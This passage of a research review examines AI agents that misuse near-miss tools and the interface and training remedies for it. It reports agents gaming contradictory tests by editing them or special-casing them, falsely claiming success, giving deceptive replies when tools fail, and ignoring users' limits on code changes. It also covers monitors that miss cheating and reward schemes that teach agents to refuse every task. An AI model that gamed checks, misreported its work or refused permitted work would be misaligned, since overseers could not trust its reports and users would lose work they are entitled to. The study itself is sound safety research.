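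| Tool | Facts it needs | Fact it produces |
|---|---|---|
| `search_events` | Date, description | Event ID |
| `create_event` | Date, description, new time | Event created |
| `update_event` | Event ID, new time | Event updated |

The harness then searches for the shortest sequence of tools that produces the goal:

1. It finds the tools that can run with the starting facts, which are `search_events` and `create_event`. Running the first would add an event ID, and running the second would add "event created".
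2. Neither result includes the goal, so the harness looks one step further. Once there is an event ID, `update_event` can run, and it produces "event updated".
3. The shortest sequence is therefore `search_events` followed by `update_event`. The harness shows the model only `search_events`, and repeats the procedure after that call. This time it shows only `update_event`.

The model still writes the calls and their inputs, but it is never shown `create_event` because that tool isn't on the shortest path to the goal.

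Babu and Iyer compared this with other ways of choosing what to show, using 102 tasks, 100 tools and four models. A second study, *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), used seven models and lists of 25, 100 and 250 tools.

| Tools shown | *ToolChoiceConfusion*: success | Wrong calls per task | *ToolMenuBench*: success | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83% | 1.25 | 32.1% | 2.78 |
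| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 22.1% | 2.56 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 22.4% | 2.59 |
| Every tool that can run now | 65% | 1.98 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
| Every tool on a path to the goal | 99% | 0.03 | 24.0% | 3.40 |
| Only the next tool on the shortest path | 99% | 0.01 | 85.7% | 0.53 |

Showing only the next tool worked best in both studies, and a shorter list was not enough by itself. Choosing tools by keyword did worse than showing all of them. A keyword filter can remove the right tool and keep others that merely resemble the request, so a developer who uses one to save space may push the agent into using a tool that does not fit the task.

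Agents shown every tool on a path to the goal succeeded 99% of the time in the first study and 24% in the second. The filter seems to have changed between the studies. In the first, it showed an average of 1.9 tools, all on a shortest path. In the second, it included tools that might appear on any valid path and showed about 26, slightly more than the filter for tools that could run. The method's success rate therefore depends heavily on how a developer defines a useful path.

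*ToolMenuBench* also tested six types of distractor separately. The best method was always to show only the next tool. It succeeded in 84.4% of tasks when the distractors were tools that would be useful only later, 88.4% with risky tools, 88.6% with tools from unrelated areas, 89.2% with tools that sounded relevant, 89.8% with wrong tools that accepted similar inputs, and 90.6% with near-duplicates.

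Near-duplicates are the distractor type most like near-miss tools, because their names or descriptions resemble the right tool's but their requirements or effects differ. The filter showed agents only about one tool at a time, so they would rarely have seen a distractor, and the high success rate is not evidence that they resist near-duplicates. Finding out which type is most tempting would require results for agents that saw the whole list, but the paper reports results only for the best method on each type.

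When the filter left only one tool on the list, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every task in the main test, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2%. Babu and Iyer note that models also differ in how they format calls and follow instructions, which a filter can't correct.

### What a filter does when nothing fits

If the harness has no `update_event`, the search described above runs out of possibilities and returns an empty list. This means that no sequence of the available tools can produce the goal, and the harness could report this to the user before the agent changes anything.

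Neither study tested this case, because every task had a correct sequence of tools. In the first study, the prompt required exactly one call at each step, and an agent that made no call failed the task. An empty list counted as a failure of the filter. Babu and Iyer suggest that a real system could then ask the user for clarification or retrieve tools that resemble the request. Asking would be sensible for the budget meeting, but retrieval would probably bring back `create_event`.

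The filter could also cause over-refusal. Suppose an agent has to move a meeting from 2 pm to 4 pm, and the list has `create_event` and `delete_event` but not `update_event`. The agent could use both tools to move the meeting, but neither produces the fact "event updated", so the filter would return an empty list. A developer could define the goal as one meeting at 4 pm and none at 2 pm, but the method would still have trouble because its tools only add facts, and deleting a meeting has to remove one. STRIPS, the 1971 planning system that inspired the method, allowed actions to add and remove facts.

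The filter also depends on correct entries. If the entry for `create_event` wrongly lists "event updated" as its result, the filter may show that tool and hide the right one. Babu and Iyer used structured entries prepared for the experiment. They suggest that developers could write entries by hand for tools where safety matters and derive the rest from documentation. Documentation that doesn't state a tool's limits would be a poor basis for these entries.

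### Giving the agent a way to stop

Developers sometimes remove the option to decline without meaning to. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a setting that requires a model to call a tool. With this setting on, a calendar agent that knows it can't move a meeting still has to call a tool. It could harmlessly call `search_events`, but if the harness then requires another call, `create_event` may be the only tool left that seems to make progress. A `cannot_complete` tool, with an input for what is missing, would let the agent decline while still satisfying the requirement.

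The best test of giving agents a way to decline concerns a related error, cheating on coding tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automated tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, so every pass counted as cheating.

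In the main experiments, the instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the harness responded to failed submissions with feedback and kept the agent working. The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task submit `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run immediately.

When agents were given a way to exit a task, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks from real software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as relatively small but give no figure in their discussion, so it is hard to judge how often agents gave up on work they could have done.

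The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the function and not modify the tests, but 1% of the time when told to stop if a test was flawed and not to adapt its code to the flawed test. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. Performance on the original problems did not differ statistically significantly between prompts. On the larger software tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and most of the improvement came after the researchers added the exit.

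Zhong and colleagues also tried limiting agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but reduced performance on ordinary tasks, because agents could no longer use them to check their work. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only access didn't stop agents from writing code that treated a particular test as a special case. Similarly, hiding `create_event` from a calendar agent would prevent the duplicate budget meeting, but the agent could no longer add a lunch.

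### Is the lack of an exit a cause?

*ImpossibleBench* gives some support to the no-exit hypothesis, that agents misuse tools partly because they have no tool for declining. The agents already had permission to stop, but the researchers also tested giving them a way to end the run. They describe the effect for three models, two of which cheated far less. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave their coding agents a hand-over tool, which also helped, although it came with new instructions.

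The Edinburgh study, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, provides evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, that agents fail to decline only because they have no way to do so. The prompt told the models to reply STOP if a tool was missing, but all nine still continued on many of the impossible tasks.

The results may differ because the harnesses do. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent that stopped making progress got more feedback and more turns, so the new option gave it a way to stop that it had lacked. In the Edinburgh study, the agent could already end the task by replying STOP. A calendar agent is more like the one in the Edinburgh study, because it can always write to the user instead of calling a tool. Adding an exit should help most where the harness requires tool calls or keeps sending the agent back to work, and less in ordinary conversation.

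A proper test would vary permission to decline and the exit tool separately. It would give some agents only an instruction that declining is acceptable, some only a `cannot_complete` tool with a neutral description, some both, and some neither. None of the experiments described here did this with near-miss tools, so the hypothesis remains plausible for certain harnesses but weak as a general explanation.

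### Having another model plan the task

A second model can check whether a task is possible before the first one acts. The Edinburgh researchers paired a planner, which broke the task into steps and identified the capabilities it required, with an executor, which then used the tools. This is the most relevant experiment on interface design because the right tools were missing, although not every remaining tool came close to fitting the task.

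According to the paper's summary, this arrangement reduced the average rate of wrong continuation across four datasets from 54.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone to 17.5% for DeepSeek with GPT-5.5 as its planner. GPT-5.5 alone wrongly continued in only 23.5% of cases, so much of the improvement came from adding a model that was already better at stopping.

The researchers also reversed the roles in several pairs, which gives a better idea of what planning adds.

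| Models | Each working alone | First model plans | Second model plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.5% and 54.6% | 17.5% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 23.5% and 57.8% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | 23.5% and 24.3% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.5-122B | 24.3% and 57.8% | 15.8% | 2.6% |

The models that were worst at stopping when they worked alone were the strictest planners. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued on more than half of the impossible tasks, but it continued on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS 120B. On τ-bench, the customer service dataset, its rate was 86.0% alone, 0.9% when it planned for GPT-OSS 120B, and zero when it planned for GPT-5.5.

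Part of the improvement could come simply from having two chances to stop. If GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek decided independently, both would continue in about 13% of cases (0.235 × 0.546). The pair did slightly worse than that when GPT-5.5 planned. But two chances can't easily explain Qwen's results as a planner. With GPT-OSS 120B, independent decisions would give about 14%, but the actual rate was 2.6%. The researchers suggest that listing the required capabilities exposes a missing tool before the model starts work, which fits these results well.

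A simpler possibility is that Qwen became much more willing to stop, whether or not the task was possible. The researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Their combined measure for the pairs doesn't correct for this, because they took the executor's success rate on possible tasks from runs without a planner. They therefore assumed that the planner never rejects a possible task.

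Signal detection theory can estimate how often planning might make Qwen wrongly stop on possible tasks. On its own, Qwen stopped on 42.2% of the impossible tasks. Suppose it also stopped on 5% of the possible ones (an invented figure). If planning made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart, stopping on 97.4% of the impossible tasks would mean also stopping on about 69% of the possible ones. If planning did help it recognize missing tools, that rate could be close to zero. Running the same pairs on the original tasks would measure the actual rate.

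Planning reduced the number of tokens needed to stop correctly for some pairs but not others. Qwen used an average of about 2,400 tokens when it worked alone, while pairs with Qwen as the planner used 1,200 to 1,300. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 alone, but pairs with GPT-5.5 as the planner used 2,500 with DeepSeek as the executor and 2,600 with Qwen. Any saving applies only to tasks that end early, since a task that goes ahead uses tokens for both the plan and the work.

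### Reviewing individual calls

A planner can still miss a problem that becomes clear only when the agent chooses a call. A gate, a check between the agent and its next step, could block that call or ask for confirmation. But a gate can also add tool calls rather than prevent unnecessary or unsuitable ones. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces G-STEP, a gate that runs when an agent is about to give its final answer. It predicts whether the agent is stopping too early and can require another step with a tool.

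On mathematics questions containing irrelevant but related text, GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning alone and 76.6% with a calculator. Some agents answered after too few calculations, which is a different problem from forced misuse, and a gate that required another tool step reportedly recovered part of the loss. The same gate might do harm when a calendar agent is about to reply that it can't move a meeting, because requiring another tool step could lead it to call `create_event`.

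A gate against forced misuse would have to check the call before it runs. One such gate could use the same entries as Babu and Iyer's filter. If the user wants to change an existing event and the proposed tool only adds events, the harness would block the call and return the reason. Unlike the filter, this gate would leave `create_event` visible for requests that need it.

Another kind could ask a second model whether the tool can do what the user wants. *ImpossibleBench* gives some idea of how reliable such a reviewer might be, although its reviewers read full transcripts of finished runs and looked for cheating on tests, not unsuitable tools. Claude models detected 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems. On larger software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 57% to 65%.

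In one of the missed cases, passing a test required the opposite of what the task called for. The agent satisfied the test and said it was preserving "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation. A reviewer of tool calls should therefore probably see the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed call, but not the agent's reasons for making it. This wouldn't help if the description were misleading, because the reviewer would read the same text as the agent.

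A gate also has to let good calls through. With the values from the first section, a successful call is worth 10, a wrong call costs 10 and declining is worth 2. Blocking a wrong call therefore gains 12, and blocking a good one loses 8. Let w be the share of calls that are wrong, s the share of wrong calls that the gate blocks, and f the share of good calls that it blocks by mistake. The gate is worth having when

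12ws > 8(1 − w)f.

Suppose 5% of calls are wrong and the gate blocks 60% of them. The left side is 0.36 and the right side is 7.6f, so the gate does more harm than good if it blocks more than about 4.7% of good calls. A gate that seems fairly accurate could easily fail this test, because good calls are much more common than wrong ones.

The developer can improve these odds with a forcing function that reviews only suspicious calls, such as a call that would add a second budget meeting on the same day. If 30% of these calls are wrong and the forcing function still blocks 60% of the wrong ones, it is worth using as long as it blocks fewer than about 39% of the good ones.

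## Which training signals cause forced misuse, and which reduce it?

Better descriptions and interfaces have to work with the habits a model acquired in training, but companies that train models can change those habits directly, mainly by changing how they score the model's attempts. The simplest score is an outcome-only reward, which gives credit for a correct final result and ignores how the agent reached it or whether it should have declined. Under this reward, a wrong call scores no worse than declining, so the chance of success needed to justify calling a tool falls to zero.

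### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They consider graders that score every response 0 or 1, always give "I don't know" a 0, and give at least one response a 1. The model is given these rules but not the right answer. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, at least one has a chance of scoring 1 and abstaining has none, so abstaining is never the best choice.

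The proof assumes that a right answer exists. If a calendar agent has no means of moving a meeting, an accurate grader gives every response 0, so declining scores the same as calling `create_event`. But if the agent estimates even a one in 10,000 chance that the call will work, calling has the higher expected score.

A grader can restore the threshold by penalizing errors. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −L, the decision rule from the first section gives a threshold of L / (1 + L), or 0.75 when L is 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that giving abstentions a score of 0.75, with no penalty for errors, has the same effect. They also suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty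 is high.

Few popular tests give a model any reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairs to real software. Developers choose data and training methods based partly on such scores, so a test can influence a model even if nobody uses it as a training reward.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, the small reasoning version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

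### How a reward becomes a habit

An incentive to guess matters only if training turns it into behaviour. Many developers now do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i gets a score rᵢ. Its advantage is

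Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average score of the group. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

If a model makes eight attempts to move the budget meeting with only `search_events` and `create_event`, an accurate outcome-only grader scores all eight 0. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. Meanwhile, training keeps rewarding tool calls on tasks that the available tools can complete.

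A grader that misses false reports of success rewards forced misuse. Suppose seven attempts honestly decline and score 0, while one creates a duplicate, falsely reports success and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the dishonest attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and each honest attempt has −1/8. Training then makes forced misuse more likely and declining less likely. OpenAI notes in its system card that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

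Rewarding honest refusals would teach the model to decline rather than misuse a tool, but only if it sometimes refuses during training. If it declines in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will include at least one refusal only about 8% of the time. Developers can make refusals more common by first training the model on written examples of declining.

### Training a model to reason and call tools

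The most direct evidence that training can increase the problem comes from *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on artificial tasks that required several tools, and rewarded them based on the outcome. One copy called tools directly, while another had to write out its reasoning before each call, with the same data, reward and settings otherwise.

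They then tested the models on requests for which the right tool was missing. ChatGPT-4o wrote the requests to match 296 tools, and human reviewers removed any that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. In half the test, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and in the other half it had no tools. The table also includes two attempts to repair the copy that reasoned.

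| Model | Failed with only an irrelevant tool | Failed with no tools | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 63.6% | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 100.0% | 90.2% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an added instruction | 98.9% | 87.5% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 71.4% | 55.8% | 0.34 |

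Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies. It counted a reply as a failure if the agent used the irrelevant tool, invented a tool, or answered directly as if it had the information. The failure rates therefore include more than forced misuse, and the paper doesn't separate the three.

A developer who ran only ordinary tests would have missed the damage and thought the training a success. After training with reasoning, the model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tool tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, while its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points.

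### Is reasoning to blame?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in failures is most closely associated with reasoning itself, not with reinforcement learning in general. But the copy that reasoned also learned much more of the task, raising its score by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy. With an irrelevant tool, failures rose by about 2.0 points for every 0.01 gained in score with reasoning and 1.5 points without it. On this measure, much of the difference in failures could reflect how far training had progressed. With no tools, the gap is wider (2.4 points against 1.1), which fits their explanation better. Comparing copies with the same score would be fairer.

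In the mathematics experiment, the same base model learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As it got better at mathematics, it failed more often on both halves of the tool test. A habit of calling tools is a harder explanation to support here, because this training used no tools. Training a copy on the same problems without written reasoning would show whether the reasoning was responsible.

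Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models with and without reasoning, using either separate versions or the same model with reasoning switched on and off. When given an irrelevant tool, the reasoning version failed more often in all eight pairs. The failure rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B, from 33.8% to 42.6% between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and from 15.5% to 21.3% for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. The test had 296 requests, so some of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but an increase in all eight pairs is unlikely to be.

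The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The score stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests. The researchers suggest that training on reasoning disturbs how a model processes tool requests. In the model trained on tool tasks, however, activity shifted by similar amounts for tool requests and mathematics problems. The shifts show that training changed how the model processes these inputs, but they do not explain why it stopped declining.

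The Edinburgh study of impossible tasks found nearly the opposite: reasoning helped two of three Qwen3.5 models stop when a tool was missing. This may be because the Edinburgh prompt included an instruction to look for missing tools first, so extra reasoning could go into that check. Yin and colleagues gave a reasoning model an irrelevant tool and prompted it to think and then call functions as needed, without mentioning what to do if none fitted. Reasoning may simply make an agent better at whatever it is prompted to do. The two studies also used different models, and neither tested the other's prompt.

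The wording of the prompt probably also explains why an added instruction barely helped in Yin and colleagues' study. They concluded that the behaviour was too deeply ingrained for a simple prompt to correct, but their instruction told the model not to use tools that it had not been given. That rules out invented tools but allows an irrelevant tool on the list, and it doesn't say that declining is acceptable. Liu and colleagues tested a clause that did prohibit substitutes, and it helped two models much more.

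### The cost of preference training

Preference training helped more than the instruction. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same request, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻. It minimizes

−log σ(β[(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)) − (log π₀(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is that probability before this training, β controls the strength of the effect, and σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

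When the right tool was missing, the better response said so and the worse one made up a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the better response called it and the worse one refused. Failures with an irrelevant tool fell from 100% to 71.4%, but the score on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of nearly half of what the model had gained in training. The researchers call this trade-off fundamental, but a test of one method on one small model can't show that, and a study by researchers at NVIDIA and Harvard found a way to avoid most of the trade-off.

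### Charging for each call

If models overuse tools because training doesn't penalize calls, a developer could add a penalty. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested this on mathematics problems, where the only tool ran Python code. Under an outcome-only reward, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The model was then trained further with a reward that balanced correctness against calls. A wrong answer scored −1. A right answer scored 1, minus 0.05 for each call, except that the right answers with the fewest calls received the full point.

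*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that, across three sets of problems, this reward cut calls per problem by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model (from 5.1 to 1.7) and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model (from 2.8 to 1.1). Average accuracy changed by only about a point, although the smaller model lost four points on one set of competition problems. Calls fell when the researchers changed the reward, which is good evidence that the original reward was a cause of the extra calls.

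The calls in question were mostly ones the model didn't need, however, and the same reward would do little about a missing tool. Let P₀ be the chance of a right answer without the tool and P₁ the chance with one call. Leaving aside the exception for economical answers, the call is worthwhile if

0.95P₁ − (1 − P₁) > P₀ − (1 − P₀), or P₁ > 1.026P₀.

The 0.05 penalty for a tool call applies only to right answers, so a failed attempt scores −1 however many calls it includes, and declining also scores −1. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a problem unaided should call the tool only if that raises its chance above about 82%. But an agent that can't move a meeting without a tool has no chance of succeeding unaided, so any chance of success justifies the call. Applying the 0.05 penalty to failed calls as well would raise that agent's threshold from zero to only 2.5%.

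The researchers also tried training on preference pairs. They had the model attempt each training problem 1,024 times, then paired correct answers that used at most one tool call with attempts at the same problem that used many. Tool use fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools, and accuracy rose slightly in both. These pairs teach a model to rely on its own knowledge, which helps with arithmetic but not with tasks like editing a calendar, which an agent can't do without a suitable tool.

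### Examples with the right tool removed

A more direct remedy is to train on tasks that lack the right tool. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, which was first released in 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest because its models are small and old. They took 10,000 ordinary tool tasks, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones, and removed necessary details from another 3,000. The model could ask for different tools or talk to the user. The training ranked a correct call highest, then either of these responses, then an unsuitable or invented call.

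Training Llama 3.1 8B on written examples cut the share of tool calls with such faults from 50.8% to 23.4%, and adding preference training cut it to 14.6%. Preference training alone lowered it only to 46.1%. This is probably because the researchers built the preference pairs from the model's own attempts, and a model that rarely declines produces few refusals to mark as preferred. More ordinary training data raised the success rate without reducing faulty calls, and the researchers suspect that this data contained too few tasks that couldn't be completed.

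In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) created examples closer to near-miss tools by having a language model read each tool's description and write a related question that the tool couldn't answer. For instance, an agent with a database of student records might be asked for the students' grades. They trained two small models on these questions and on others that required a call or lacked a needed detail. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

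| Training | Chose the right kind of response | Called a tool when it had none | Left irrelevant tools alone | Called a suitable tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool data | 49.1% | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary data mixed with the new examples | 68.2% | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary data, then preference pairs | 70.0% | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Adding the examples to ordinary training made the model too cautious, and its correct calls fell by almost five points. Preference pairs improved every measure, except that the smaller model lost about four points on correct calls. Half of these pairs protected the model's skill with tools by contrasting a correct call with a flawed one, such as one with a wrong or missing input.

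The researchers generated the questions for the first two measures in much the same way as the training data, so these measures may overstate how well the training transfers. The last two measures come from the Berkeley leaderboard, whose irrelevant tools are easier to recognize as unsuitable than tools that almost fit the task. Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler method, pairing tools at random with unrelated requests, but it made the smaller model less likely to call tools even when they fit.

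Developers can also hide tool names during training by replacing a name such as `create_event` with a meaningless label, such as `tool_7`, that changes from one example to the next. The model could then learn what a tool does only from its description, and could not develop a preference for a familiar name. This should help most if agents misuse tools because of the tools' names. But Li, Qiao and Gao found that names seldom had a clear effect, so the benefit for newer models may be modest. Hiding names also would not help an agent that reads the description correctly and calls the tool anyway.

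### Rewarding the decision itself

Reinforcement learning can score the decision to call a tool separately from the final result. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the *When2Call* training data. For each request, the model had to answer directly, call a tool, ask for information, or say it couldn't help. They compared a reward for correct decisions with their own reward, TRUST, which also accounts for the model's confidence.

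| Training | Correct decisions | Called a tool when it had none | Wrongly answered directly | Multi-turn tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.0% |
| Reward for correct decisions | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 49.6% |

The plain reward nearly eliminated calls to nonexistent tools, but the model gave more unsupported answers instead, and its score on multi-turn tasks fell by more than half. Measuring only tool calls would not have revealed either problem. With TRUST, the model made more calls to nonexistent tools than with the plain reward, but it made better decisions overall and kept most of its skill on longer tasks.

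The plain reward also made the model more confident in its mistakes. The proportion of cases that Zhou and colleagues classed as wrong but confident rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. This matters for the checks described in the previous section, because a harness that reviews only the calls an agent seems unsure about would miss most of these mistakes.

TRUST measures confidence by perplexity, a number that is low when the model finds its own text highly probable. Let m be the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones. The reward for the decision is multiplied by

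c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1)).

Before this multiplication, the right decision earns 3 points. When the agent should decline, asking a question instead earns 2 and calling a tool earns 1. If the model is equally confident in right and wrong decisions, m is 0 and c is 0.5, so declining correctly earns 1 point more than a wrong call. If right decisions have a perplexity of 1.1 and wrong ones 1.3, c is about 0.88 and the difference grows to 1.76 points. The reward therefore favours a model that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

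On the Berkeley leaderboard's test with irrelevant tools, TRUST training raised the model's score from 79.2% to 84.8%. The gain was smaller than on *When2Call*, whose training questions closely resemble its test questions. The study doesn't report a separate result for near-miss tools.

### When a model learns to decline everything

A reward for declining can easily make an agent decline too often. Suppose 80% of training tasks are possible, and an agent that attempts a possible task succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows the average reward for three behaviors, using invented values.

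| Reward | Always call | Always decline | Call only on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 1, wrong call 0, declining 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Success 1, wrong call −1, declining 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Success 1, wrong call −3, declining 0 | −1.08 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Success 1, wrong call 0, declining 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Success 1, wrong call 0, declining 0.7 on impossible tasks only | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

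An agent gains nothing from recognizing impossible tasks under the outcome-only reward in the top row, but it does gain with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, or a reward of 0.7 for every refusal, the agent does best by declining everything, because its 60% success rate even on possible tasks is below the respective thresholds of 0.75 and 0.7.

The right values therefore depend on how capable the agent is. If it succeeded on 90% of possible tasks, calling tools only on possible tasks would be the best policy under every reward in the table except the outcome-only one, where always calling would score just as well. Early in training, a model fails so often that even a mild penalty may teach it to decline, and then it rarely attempts the tasks it needs for practice. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves could avoid this.

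Results on question answering are consistent with this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which didn't involve tools, varied the reward for saying "I don't know" and found that it directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

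Rewarding refusals only when the task is impossible, as in the bottom row, avoids the trap, but the developer has to know which tasks are impossible. Even the Edinburgh researchers' careful method mislabelled a few, and training on such labels would reward an agent for refusing tasks it could have completed with a legitimate substitute.

### What OpenAI aims for and what tests find

A company can state the behaviour it wants without training a model to produce it. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's written guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. An outcome-only reward conflicts with this ranking because it scores no answer and a wrong answer the same. The ranking also doesn't specify how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Penalties of 1 and 3 both fit it, but in the example above, with a penalty of 1 the agent learns to recognize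 impossible tasks, and with a penalty of 3 it learns to refuse everything. Kalai and colleagues similarly call the ranking vague because it contains no numbers.

While training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the agent didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools, made them return error codes, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image. OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3.

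| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies when an image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

These are large improvements, and the measure is relevant because it covers what the agent tells the user. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, and OpenAI reports no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much that training contributed. The gain was only nine points in the bottom row, a general test of unanswerable questions that resembles the training less than the other three tests do.

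A disabled tool is easier to notice than one that almost fits the task, so a model could learn to report errors honestly and still trust a call that ran without an error but did the wrong thing.

Outside tests suggest that the lesson transfers unevenly. On Zhong and colleagues' contradictory software tasks, GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3 until the researchers gave both models a way to end the run. In Liu and colleagues' tasks with a missing tool, GPT-5 declined more often than GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5, so its successors didn't reliably keep what it had learned about missing tools.

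Other aims may have the opposite effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model as asking for less guidance than earlier models and working until it finishes. OpenAI also replayed parts of its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and used a monitoring system to look for misaligned behaviour. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, though nearly all the cases were minor. It was significantly more likely to ignore a user's limits on what code it could change, and to start acting when the user had only asked a question. Both faults fit Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 is more inclined to act than GPT-5 was, though neither is forced misuse.

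## Which human findings plausibly carry over to agents?

An agent might force a tool onto a task because its training never rewarded declining, so it could behave like Luchins's students for a very different reason. Claims that a human finding carries over to agents therefore differ in strength. The weakest requires only a conditions test, which a finding passes if the circumstances that cause an error in people also cause it in agents. A finding passes a remedies test if what reduces the error in people also reduces it in agents, and a mechanism test if the same process causes the error in both.

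A study of brainstorming shows that a human finding can pass the conditions test but fail the remedies test. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 99 people who each thought of ten fitness products, and counted how many new categories each idea added, up to a maximum of three. Early ideas narrowed later ones to about the same degree in both. People added an average of 1.020 categories per idea, and GPT-4o added 1.023. They then had GPT-4o and another group of people write ten short summaries and revise them. GPT-4o's average rose to 1.354, but people's hardly changed, at 1.035.

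The instructions differed slightly, however. The researchers told the model to make its ideas more distinct from one another, but told people to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. Ten ideas can all change without becoming more distinct from one another, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

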